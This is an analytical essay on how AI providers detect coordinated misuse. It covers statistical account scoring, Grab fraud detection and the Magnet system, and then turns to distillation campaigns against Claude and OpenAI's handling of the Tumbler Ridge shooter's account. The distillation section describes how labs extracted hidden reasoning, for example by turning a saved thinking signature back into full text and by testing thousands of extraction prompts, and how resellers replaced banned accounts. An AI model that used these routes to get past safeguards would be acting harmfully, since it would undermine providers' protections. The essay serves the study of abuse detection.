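A provider can be nearly certain that misuse is happening without knowing who is responsible. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a way to detect the mass collection of a model's answers to train another model. The detector compares the topics of each batch of 1,500 queries, taken as a whole, with those of past harmless traffic. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of harmless batches. It caught 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of the queries came from an attacker, and 59% when a twentieth did. But an alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't show which queries are the attacker's, and even in the batches with more attack queries, nine out of ten came from other people.

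To identify the accounts behind a pattern in the batch, a provider needs more evidence, such as which accounts repeatedly appear when something is wrong, what they have in common, or what each has obtained from the model.

### Accounts that keep turning up

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, tested the first of these ideas on Amazon product reviews. Their system starts with the number of reviews that gave a product one star, two stars and so on during a given period, without data on who wrote them. It calculates how distorted these ratings are compared with the product's usual ones. It opens the log of participants only after calculating this number, which it then adds to the score of every account that took part.

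The order prevents circular reasoning. A system that uses suspicious accounts to identify a suspicious week, and then uses that week to identify suspicious accounts, can end up confirming its initial assumption.

The distortion of interval *t* is

d(t) = W(t) − b(t)

Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance between the observed ratings and the usual ones, which measures how much of the distribution would have to move and how far. If a tenth of the reviews shifted from four stars to five, *W* would be 0.1. The second term, *b*, is the distance that chance alone would produce in a sample of the same size with no manipulation. Small samples tend to differ from the usual pattern by chance, so without this correction an account would build up a high score just by writing many reviews. In a simulation with no manipulation, the raw distance averaged 0.045 per interval, and the corrected distance was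 very close to zero.

An account's score is then

S(u) = sum over all intervals of a(u,t) × d(t)

where *a(u,t)* is the number of actions that account *u* took in interval *t*. Quiet intervals can have negative values, which offset positive ones, so being active is not enough to raise a score.

### When guilty and innocent accounts separate

The method can work only if the misuse visibly changes something the provider measures and the same accounts, or accounts the provider can link, take part repeatedly. Those accounts must also be active during the distorted intervals more often than innocent accounts with the same overall activity.

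Guo and colleagues derive the expected gap between the two groups. If we ignore the effect of an account's own actions on the evidence, their result simplifies to

gap per interval = q × (1 − p) × (μ₁ − μ₀)

where *q* is the share of intervals in which an account of either kind is active, *p* is the share of intervals in which the campaign is running, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average distortion with and without the campaign. The formula assumes that campaign accounts act only while the campaign is running and that innocent accounts come and go independently of it.

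Here is an example with invented numbers. A provider sorts each hour's requests into five levels of risk and measures the distance between that mix and normal traffic. A phishing campaign runs in 20 of 100 hours. In those 20 hours the distance is 0.15. Chance alone would produce 0.05, so the excess, *d*, is 0.10. In the other 80 hours *d* averages zero. Every account is active in ten hours and makes one request in each.

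| Account | Hours active during the campaign | Other active hours | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign account | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Typical innocent account | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Innocent company whose scheduled job runs at the same times | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |

The first two accounts differ by 0.8, as the formula predicts (100 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.10). Coincidence is a fairly small problem. Among a million innocent accounts that each chose ten hours at random, about 24 would have eight or more of those hours fall in campaign hours, and probably none would have all ten. But real customers don't choose their hours at random, and the company with the scheduled job gets the same score as the criminals.

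The gap also depends on having quiet hours for comparison. If the campaign ran for 90 of the 100 hours, the gap would fall to 0.1, and if it ran for all of them there would be no gap, however obvious the distortion. In the study's simulations, a campaign account always outscored an innocent one when the campaign was active 20% of the time. This fell to about 74% of comparisons when the campaign was active 90% of the time, and to about 51%, close to chance, when it was always active. A provider can therefore have a strong aggregate signal that this method cannot trace to anyone.

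### Results on Amazon reviews

The main data were reviews of home and kitchen products. Guo and colleagues used the first 120 reviews of each product to learn its usual ratings. In each run, they took 2,000 products, picked a block of 30 later reviews for each, and changed six ratings in each block to five stars. They assigned the fake ratings to 1,500 invented accounts, each reviewing eight products.

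Each invented account had a twin with an identical history, except that the twin's reviews appeared among the original ratings. The manipulating account scored higher in 74.4% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This test compared manipulated and clean versions of the same reviews. No real platform has both versions, but scores calculated without that comparison separated the groups about equally well. An account's own fake review could have inflated its score by adding to the distortion it was blamed for, but the figure rose to 77.9% when the researchers removed each account's own review from the calculation.

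A further test changed the spread of each product's ratings but not the average, for example by turning a pair of middling ratings into a high one and a low one. Only 55.7% of the blocks then looked more distorted than before, which is rather poor evidence about single events. Repetition made it good evidence about accounts. After eight appearances, 90.9% of the manipulating accounts scored higher than their twins.

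The last test was closest to what a provider would face. Guo and colleagues ranked the 1,500 invented accounts among about 1.68 million real ones. An investigator working down the list would have to check 5,144 accounts to find half of the invented ones, so about one in seven accounts checked would be invented. That is far better than picking at random, which would find about one in 1,100. But ranking accounts by number of reviews would have found half of the invented ones after 907 checks, because few real customers had reviewed eight of these products.

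To remove that advantage, the researchers compared the invented accounts only with real ones that had exactly eight reviews. Of the invented accounts, 42.6% scored above the 95th percentile of the real ones. If a provider flagged every account above that threshold, fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be guilty, assuming that the real accounts in the study were all innocent and that one of the provider's accounts in 1,000 was guilty, as in the earlier base-rate example.

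Ordinary change over time is another source of error. People's opinions of kitchen products drifted enough that later reviews, which the researchers had not altered, showed an average corrected distortion of 0.104. The fake ratings in the main experiment added only 0.076 on average. An AI provider's traffic probably drifts too, with new models, exam seasons and news events, and every account active at such times would gain points. Guo and colleagues recommend that a system make no judgment where normal behavior is poorly modeled, and they intend the scores for investigation rather than automatic enforcement.

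### Weak signals at a shared destination

Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company in Southeast Asia, got much higher precision by looking at where suspicious accounts converged than by looking at promotional code use alone. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026), written by two Grab employees, describes a fraud in which thousands of fake passenger accounts used the codes to pay for fictitious trips with complicit drivers. Using a code was a very weak signal because honest passengers like discounts too. On one day, only about 16% of the people using codes were confirmed fraudsters.

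He and Loh therefore counted the codes by driver and compared each driver's share with the average:

z = (driver's share − overall share) / √(overall share × (1 − overall share) / number of trips)

As a made-up example, if passengers use codes on 20% of all trips, a driver with 100 trips should have about 20 discounted ones, give or take four. A driver with 90 discounted trips out of 100 would have a *z* of 17.5. The actual method also pulls drivers with few trips toward the average, so that two discounted rides in a row don't make someone a suspect. Fake accounts run by one group don't behave independently, so the usual statistical tables don't apply to these scores, and He and Loh instead recommend a threshold of 40, above the highest scores they saw in periods without an attack (around 20 to 30).

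At a threshold of 10, the method flagged 84 drivers and 3,650 passengers who had used codes with them. Human reviewers had blocked 3,322 of those passengers as fraudsters, a precision of 91%. The other 328 may include fraudsters the reviewers missed, but some were presumably ordinary people who used a coupon and happened to get a dishonest driver. At a threshold of 40, precision rose to 93.7%, but the method missed about a tenth of the fraudsters who had used codes.

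In another case, criminals used stolen credit cards to load money into fake accounts and spent it at a few colluding merchants. The signal was a suspicious device, such as a phone emulator or a phone shared by many accounts, which has no obvious connection to stolen cards. The method flagged 466 users at seven merchants, but only 81 were on the police list of fraudsters. He and Loh randomly sampled 20 of the other 385, found that Grab had since deactivated all 20, and estimated from this that true precision was at least 87%. The police list was clearly incomplete, but a company's decision to close an account is weaker evidence than an independent finding of fraud. The signal also covered only 56% of the fraudsters known to the police, so the method could not have found the rest.

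The formula may matter less than how concentrated the fraud is. When He and Loh reanalyzed both cases at the highest threshold, counting the suspicious users linked to each driver or merchant picked out the same drivers and merchants as the formula. On a public dataset with planted fraud, where the pattern was less extreme, the formula's precision was 92%, compared with 57% for counting.

He and Loh explain the concentration by cost. A criminal can create accounts cheaply, but getting the money out requires a driver or merchant with a verified identity, who is expensive to replace. An AI provider's records usually contain no such bottleneck. For example, the money from a phishing campaign goes to a bank account the provider never sees. The provider could instead group accounts by payment card, device, network address, or the web address in their phishing emails. It is unclear whether this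 would reach 90% precision, since thousands of innocent students can share a university network with an abuser.

### Linking accounts by what people write

Similar text can also connect accounts. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined Chinese-language activity on the Japanese-language part of X and linked 734,173 accounts through near-identical posts. It found that X had suspended 96.8% of these accounts, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. The study cautions against treating this difference as a measure of accuracy, because X doesn't publish its reasons for suspending accounts. X may also have been looking for the same repeated text.

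Linking accounts becomes much harder when the texts differ. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), language models searched for accounts belonging to the same person. At 99% precision, they found 45.1% of the matches between LinkedIn and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, but only 2.8% when connecting Reddit users across different film forums. The match rate for chatbot prompts could fall anywhere in this range, since some people tell a chatbot about their lives in detail and others send only a scripted request for an email template.

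*Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) points out that this kind of linking can also expose whistleblowers and others with good reason to stay anonymous. The study examines how writers' demographic characteristics affect errors in style matching. If a provider's matching is worse for some groups, innocent members of those groups are more likely to lose their accounts over someone else's conduct.

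A provider can reduce errors by combining different kinds of evidence. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) shows that with *M* independent and equally informative kinds, the weakest detectable signal shrinks by a factor of √M. Four such kinds, for example timing, text, payments and devices, would halve it. Guo and colleagues saw a similar benefit from adding a measure of how often accounts reviewed the same products together. In a mixed test, the chance of ranking a guilty account above an innocent one was 62% with their original score alone, 75% with the new measure alone and 87% with both.

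### What one account has collected

Isak and Dressman (2026) propose Magnet, a detection system that looks at what a single user has obtained from a model over many conversations. A phishing kit, for example, needs a fake login page, an email and a way to collect passwords, and a reviewer who saw only one of these might reasonably think it harmless. For Magnet, experts list the components of each kind of attack. After every conversation, a language model reads only the assistant's output and records a yes or no for each component. Magnet merges these records under the user's ID and flags the user once they have obtained a set fraction of the components of any one attack.

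The system ignores what users say about their purpose, because anyone can claim to be a student. It also counts each component only once, so 50 login pages count the same as one. It gives reviewers a readable reason for each flag, such as that the user has four of the five components of a phishing kit.

In Isak and Dressman's test on 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75% of the misuse. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of misuse caught, was 84%, implying a precision of about 95%. A detector that judged each conversation separately was about as precise but caught only 44.6% of the misuse.

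The test set was balanced between misuse and harmless use, unlike real traffic. If exactly half of the scenarios were harmless, the figures imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about six of 168, or 3.6%. At that rate, a provider with a million accounts and 1,000 misusers would catch 750 of them but also flag about 36,000 innocent people, so only about 2% of flagged accounts would belong to misusers. Six errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but even if it were 1%, only about 7% of flagged accounts would belong to misusers.

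Merging records over time may add errors that a short test doesn't reveal. Magnet never removes a component, so long-standing customers collect more of them. A web developer who builds a login page in January and writes code for password-reset emails in June has obtained two parts of a phishing kit through ordinary work. Removing components after a set time would help, but it would also make the system miss slow attacks. Magnet can find only attacks that an expert has already described, and its researchers developed it on just two, phishing and incendiary devices.

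### Innocent groups look coordinated too

The main obstacle for all methods that look for groups is that ordinary people coordinate constantly. For example, hundreds of students paste the same problem into a chatbot before a homework deadline, and a company sends thousands of requests from one template through several accounts.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) planted 50 accounts among real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. These accounts jointly collected answers to train another model, and Khilar looked for groups of accounts whose queries were unusual when taken together. On 17 weeks of data held out for a final test, his detectors caught a simple campaign in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, 94 to 100% of the accounts that one detector flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged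 at most 31% of the campaign's accounts. The planted accounts made up 14 to 50% of each test population, a far larger share than a real provider would face.

He then replaced the campaign with harmless teams evaluating the model on a standard set of math questions. The same detector raised an alarm in 79 to 80% of weeks, about as often as for the campaign, because it could only detect that a group of accounts shared an unusual topic.

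A better algorithm can't always fix this. Suppose a harmless team is active in 10% of weeks, its queries are statistically identical to a campaign's, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. Any test of the queries would flag the team, when active, as often as the campaign, so it could catch the campaign at most 10% of the time (1% divided by 10%). To get past the proven limits of monitoring queries, a provider needs other information. It could, for instance, ask the customer what the accounts are for.

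Social networks faced this problem years before AI providers did. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) describes a classifier trained to tell state-backed campaigns on Twitter from legitimate communities. Its precision was 98.5% on groups it had been trained on but at best 64.1% on new ones. It misclassified members of the U.S. Congress as a disinformation campaign when they all posted about the State of the Union address, and did the same with British members of Parliament when they marked Remembrance Sunday.

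Closer coordination also does not mean worse intentions. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) found that one coordinated group consisted of activists holding a protest, while a group with signs of malicious intent was among the least coordinated. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) explains that coordination, fakery and harm are separate properties, and that researchers have been much better at detecting coordination than at telling whether it is harmful. An AI provider has an advantage in judging harm because it can read what the accounts received. If 300 accounts ask about the same subject, a reviewer can usually tell within minutes whether they are doing calculus homework or impersonating a bank.

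### Does a score count as specific knowledge?

Most of the scores in these studies identify an account but are only weak evidence that it is misusing the service. A ranking like the one on Amazon data, where about one in seven of the accounts checked was guilty, only gives a provider a reason to investigate. The same is true of a Magnet flag in ordinary traffic until someone reads the conversations behind it. If the reviewer finds a working copy of a bank's login page and the email that leads to it, the provider has specific knowledge from that moment.

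Grab's scores are a harder case. Their precision is 91 to 94%, so a company that had such scores and ordered its staff not to investigate would probably be willfully blind under *Global-Tech*. But the evidence against any one passenger is mostly that other people who rode with the same driver were fraudsters. An innocent passenger can't easily rebut that, and Grab has a person review the case before it blocks anyone.

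A legal standard that depends on specific knowledge would also affect which calculations providers choose to run. The method of Guo and colleagues has a natural stopping point between measuring the distortion and examining individual accounts. A provider that stopped there would know only that misuse was happening, which would probably protect it under *Redbubble* but perhaps not under *Omega*.

A duty to investigate unusual accounts, like drug distributors' duty to investigate unusual orders, suits these scores better than a test of the provider's knowledge, because it doesn't treat a high score as proof. The threshold for investigating would have to reflect the detector's precision in the provider's own traffic, because a detector that is right 95% of the time in a balanced test may be right in only 2% of the cases it flags in use. At that rate, investigating every flag would mean reading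 the conversations of about 49 innocent people for each misuser found.

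## The distillation campaigns against Claude

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A distillation campaign uses a competitor's model on a mass scale, in breach of the provider's terms. Anthropic described such campaigns against Claude in February, June and September 2026, each time blaming Chinese AI companies.

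A single request from one of these campaigns can look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a sample prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". A real analyst might send the same prompt. But Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

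The sample prompt asks for reasoning because a model's step-by-step working is valuable training data. Providers usually hide the full reasoning, so distillers try to make the model write it out. They may also ask it to criticize another model's reasoning, or to grade answers and explain the grades. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that people also use all of these methods for innocent purposes, which makes detection difficult.

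### February: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

In February, Anthropic accused three companies of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its terms of service.

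MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and write censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these versions to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An honest app developer might also switch on release day, so this behavior would have been weak evidence of misuse on its own.

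### June: Alibaba

Anthropic made its next accusation in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. Euronext (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic attributed them to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. In about six weeks, this campaign produced more exchanges than the three in the February disclosure combined.

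### September: seven companies

By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese labs: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Each request from Alibaba's system included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before its final answer. Alibaba then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models.

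Moonshot and DeepSeek worked differently. According to Anthropic, they secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' and saved the exchanges for training. Those requests would have looked ordinary because real customers had written them for their own purposes. Some customers exposed secrets this way, including an engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise who shared internal code and working passwords with what they thought was Moonshot's model.

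### How the two Alibaba counts overlap

The June count covers April 22 to June 5, and the September count covers May 1 to July 31, so 36 of the 45 days in the June count are also in the September count. Anthropic doesn't say in its September report whether the 151 million exchanges include those in the June letter. Adding the two figures gives about 180 million, which probably counts many exchanges twice. If the June traffic was spread evenly, about 23 million of its 28.8 million exchanges fell in May or later. If the September count includes those, the total from April 22 to July 31 would be about 157 million.

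The June letter implies 640,000 exchanges a day. If the September count includes the 23 million exchanges from the shared period, the other 128 million would have come in the 56 days after June 5, at about 2.3 million a day. Either the campaign grew to more than three times its earlier rate, or Anthropic later linked older traffic to Alibaba that it had missed in June.

The account numbers are also hard to reconcile. The June letter cites almost 25,000 accounts, while the September report describes two main pools and gives the size of only one, which had nearly 5,000.

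### What the averages hide

The table shows the average number of exchanges per account per day, calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, September report, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 | About 850 |
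| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Zhipu, requests to clean up captured reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |

The Zhipu average assumes that its exchange and account counts cover the same ten days.

Neither 26 nor 850 exchanges a day proves that an account is misusing Claude. A person using Claude at work could easily have 26. An account with 850 averages about one request every 100 seconds around the clock, which is too often for someone typing but normal for an app with thousands of users. Automated coding tools can also make many requests for a single task.

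The average of 26 is also right only if every account was active for all 45 days, which is unlikely. The campaign's totals would be the same if 3,500 accounts were active on a typical day. Each would then have made about 183 exchanges that day and lasted a little over six days before being banned or replaced.

Averages also hide differences between accounts. If a tenth of the 25,000 accounts made 90% of the exchanges, those accounts averaged 230 exchanges a day each, and the rest averaged fewer than three. An account's total traffic could also exceed its share of the campaign, because the services that supply these accounts often mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

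A limit on each account would therefore achieve little. A cap of 500 exchanges a day would have affected the average Alibaba account on the busiest day, but Alibaba could have sent the same 3 million exchanges through 6,000 accounts instead of 3,500. The cap would also have restricted every legitimate app with more than 500 exchanges a day.

### From accounts to an organization

To attribute a campaign, Anthropic has to show that the accounts are connected and then work out who is behind them. In the DeepSeek case, the accounts shared payment methods, had identical usage patterns and sent their traffic in coordinated bursts. This suggested one operator was dividing the work among them.

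Anthropic then used request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request, to trace those accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product plans. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and other signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

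Many of these accounts belong to resellers, so shared infrastructure, such as a common payment card or network address, might identify only the reseller. Anthropic found that some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To connect particular requests to Alibaba, Anthropic needs evidence specific to Alibaba, such as the fixed instruction in its prompts.

The same resellers also serve people whose only offense is getting around the regional ban. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists university professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among the customers. If Anthropic attributed everything on a shared network to one lab, it would blame that lab for these customers' activity too.

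Anthropic said in both February and September that it had "high confidence" in its attributions. It gave no probability, and outsiders can't examine the account records behind them. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave the attributions some support in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China), according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Anthropic accused all of these companies except StepFun, plus two others. But the agencies may have relied partly on information from Anthropic and other AI companies, so their advisory isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

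A mistaken attribution could do more damage than a mistaken ban, because an appeal can restore an account but can't undo a fall in a company's share price. Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 4.8% in Hong Kong after the June accusation became public.

### How the accused have responded

Alibaba had no comment on the June letter (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models*) and did not immediately respond to the September accusations (Reuters, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

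China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27, after American officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) dismisses the accusations as lacking any evidence or legal basis. The ministry said that Chinese companies release models very soon after American ones and that some Chinese models lead the world. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

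The short gap between releases is weak support for the ministry's position. MiniMax allegedly began collecting answers from a new Claude model within a day, so a company that distills could also release its own model quickly. The complaint about a double standard is fairer, since AI companies themselves face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work without permission. But many Chinese models are free to download, and distilling a model whose license permits it is different from using fake accounts to take answers from one whose terms forbid it. The ministry's statement didn't address the fake accounts.

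*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused companies in September.

### Why banning accounts fell short

Anthropic calls the resellers' networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each banned one. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other pool.

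Uren describes the market that supplies these accounts. Some businesses register them in bulk, while others provide foreign phone numbers for text-message codes or a way to pay in local currency. If a provider demands identification, a supplier can forge it or send agents to a low-income country to recruit a real person to complete the check. Customers then connect through "transfer stations", servers that hide where a request came from. Their prices can be 70 to 90% below the official price, partly because the resellers exploit free sign-up credits and share one subscription among several people. Resellers also sell logs of their customers' conversations to companies that want training data.

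Faster bans raise a reseller's costs but don't necessarily stop it. For example, a reseller that needs 3,500 working accounts, each lasting ten days on average, would have to open 350 new ones a day. If Anthropic cut their average life to five days, the reseller would have to open 700 a day, but it could still carry the same traffic. Bans reduce the traffic only when replacement accounts become too expensive or too slow to open.

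Some campaigns don't depend on a lab having accounts. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that people used to reach Claude. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax. Closing accounts cannot recover transcripts that a lab has already bought or saved.

### What Anthropic changed

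Anthropic now tries to attribute groups of suspicious accounts to an organization so it can act against the whole operation. It can require an identity check when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. In February it said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because resellers often used these routes to open accounts.

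Other measures make Claude's answers less useful to anyone who might copy them. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the original. Developers also receive a "thinking signature", a reference that lets Anthropic's system look up the full reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the signature, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into the full text. Another lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

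With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation, because attackers often edit these to make Claude reveal that reasoning. The restriction also applies to honest developers, some of whom presumably edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons such as shortening a conversation.

A stronger defense at one company can push the problem to another. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on computer security but gave up after Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. It then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its employees thought those models had weaker protections.

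Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, reports that company lawyers advise limiting this sharing because cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust problems. She recommends that the Justice Department issue guidance allowing companies to coordinate their defenses against distillation and other misuse. In its June letter, Anthropic also asked for clearer antitrust rules.

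Anthropic also wants the government to penalize the labs. Current export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026). In June two senators planned an amendment that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies found to be improperly using American models' answers. Uren doubts that restrictions short of an outright ban on access would work, because the resellers make too much money to give up. He thinks penalties for particular companies are more promising but could damage US relations with China.

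### When the provider is the victim

No law required Anthropic to look for these campaigns, but it had a strong business reason to do so. A rival could use Claude's answers to build a cheaper competitor while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Eastland reports that US officials estimate unauthorized distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars. Anthropic also loses little revenue by banning accounts that use stolen cards or free credits.

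Anthropic's stated reasons go beyond its business interests. It argues that a copied model lacks Claude's safeguards and could help people make weapons or attack computers. The campaigns also harmed other people, including customers whose API keys resellers stole and users whose private conversations the labs forwarded. But Anthropic would have had a business reason to act even if none of these people had been harmed. It has much less incentive to act when someone uses Claude to defraud a stranger.

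If Anthropic can link thousands of accounts and track their replacements when its own product is at stake, it seems fair to expect similar work when the victims are outsiders. One objection is that distillation is easier to detect because it requires so much traffic. A thousand phishing accounts with 20 exchanges each per day would produce 20,000 a day, compared with nearly 3 million on Alibaba's busiest day.

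The reply is partly right, because a lone scammer who sends 40 requests from one account leaves no pattern across accounts. But Anthropic has traced much smaller campaigns than the one in the June letter. DeepSeek's February campaign involved about 150,000 exchanges, roughly 0.5% of the number in that letter, and Xiaomi's accounts averaged only 13 exchanges a day. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts partly through payment methods, timing and request metadata, and an organized fraud ring could leave the same traces.

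Anthropic has used similar evidence to protect other people. It found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 20 deceptive dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, the apps used over 4,700 invented personas to talk to at least 25,000 people, who thought they were meeting real matches. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed how the studio made money from the deception. The studio used the same kind of reseller network as the distillers. Anthropic banned its accounts, including a large set of throwaway organizations, and shared its findings with other AI companies. The operation was also large, with about 2.36 million messages sent in those two weeks, but its daily traffic was about one-eighteenth of Alibaba's peak.

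Distillation by a Chinese lab is also easier to act on because the lab isn't allowed to use Claude at all. Once Anthropic knows who is behind the accounts, it doesn't have to prove what they are used for. In May 2026 it relied on the same rule to ban the accounts of researchers who were using Claude to redesign toxins. Their work could have led to medicines or weapons, and Anthropic's biological safety classifier had let most of it through by design. Because the researchers had evaded its regional restrictions, Anthropic didn't need to decide whether their work was dangerous. A phishing gang in a supported country doesn't break this rule, so someone has to establish what its accounts are producing.

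Toner warns that too much attention to distillation could divert resources from detecting more serious misuse, such as Chinese cyberattacks. Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of misuse, including espionage, fraud and surveillance, so the company investigates harm to others too. But the published cases don't show how it divides its investigators' time, or how many fraud rings it would find if it searched for them as hard as it does for distillers.

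## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: a flagged account and no police report

Anthropic had to connect thousands of accounts to an organization to attribute the distillation campaigns. OpenAI had a much more direct signal in June 2025, when its systems flagged a single ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the conversations and OpenAI closed the account, but it did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she killed her mother and younger brother at home, five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

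### The second account

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI concluded that she had broken the rules but that it had not seen "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

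OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who return, including those banned over violence, but it failed to stop Van Rootselaar from opening a second account. OpenAI discovered that account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police. O'Leary doesn't explain how Van Rootselaar got past the system. But if her name was enough to find the second account, OpenAI probably held details that it could have compared with those from the first.

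Closing accounts is most of what a provider needs to do about some kinds of misuse, such as spam, because the spammer has to keep paying for new accounts. The danger in this case was that Van Rootselaar might shoot someone. Closing her account did little to prevent that, because she could open another, use a different company's chatbot or plan without one. According to OpenAI, a ban makes clear to users that they have crossed a line. The ban therefore alerted Van Rootselaar, but OpenAI told no one who could have checked on her.

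OpenAI could have left the account open and monitored it, which might have made her intentions clearer. But the company would then have kept serving someone it suspected of planning violence.

### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

In April, seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Global News' *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that the families sued on behalf of five people who died and two who were injured. On September 2, students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more complaints. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* covers the province's own suit, filed on September 21.

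The victims and families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Aiding and abetting is much harder to prove, because the *Taamneh* decision, which involved Twitter, required conscious participation in the wrong. The province alleges that OpenAI was negligent and that its product was unsafe. According to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the province wants money for the emergency response and the town's recovery, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it detects and responds to threats of violence.

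The table compares OpenAI's statements with the allegations, which no court has tested. Most of the allegations come from *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

| Issue | OpenAI's account | What the lawsuits allege |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag in June 2025 | An automated system detected the account | The system flagged "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Human review | Reviewers considered whether to refer the account to the police | The safety team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police |
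| Who made the decision | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, had no part in it | Lehane or someone under him overruled the team, and Altman approved |
| Reason | The conversations did not meet the threshold for a referral | Executives wanted to protect OpenAI's image |
| Second account | OpenAI learned of it only after the shooting | Van Rootselaar used it to continue planning the attack |

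The most serious dispute is whether executives overruled their investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false". He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part in such decisions. The complaint makes its allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct evidence.

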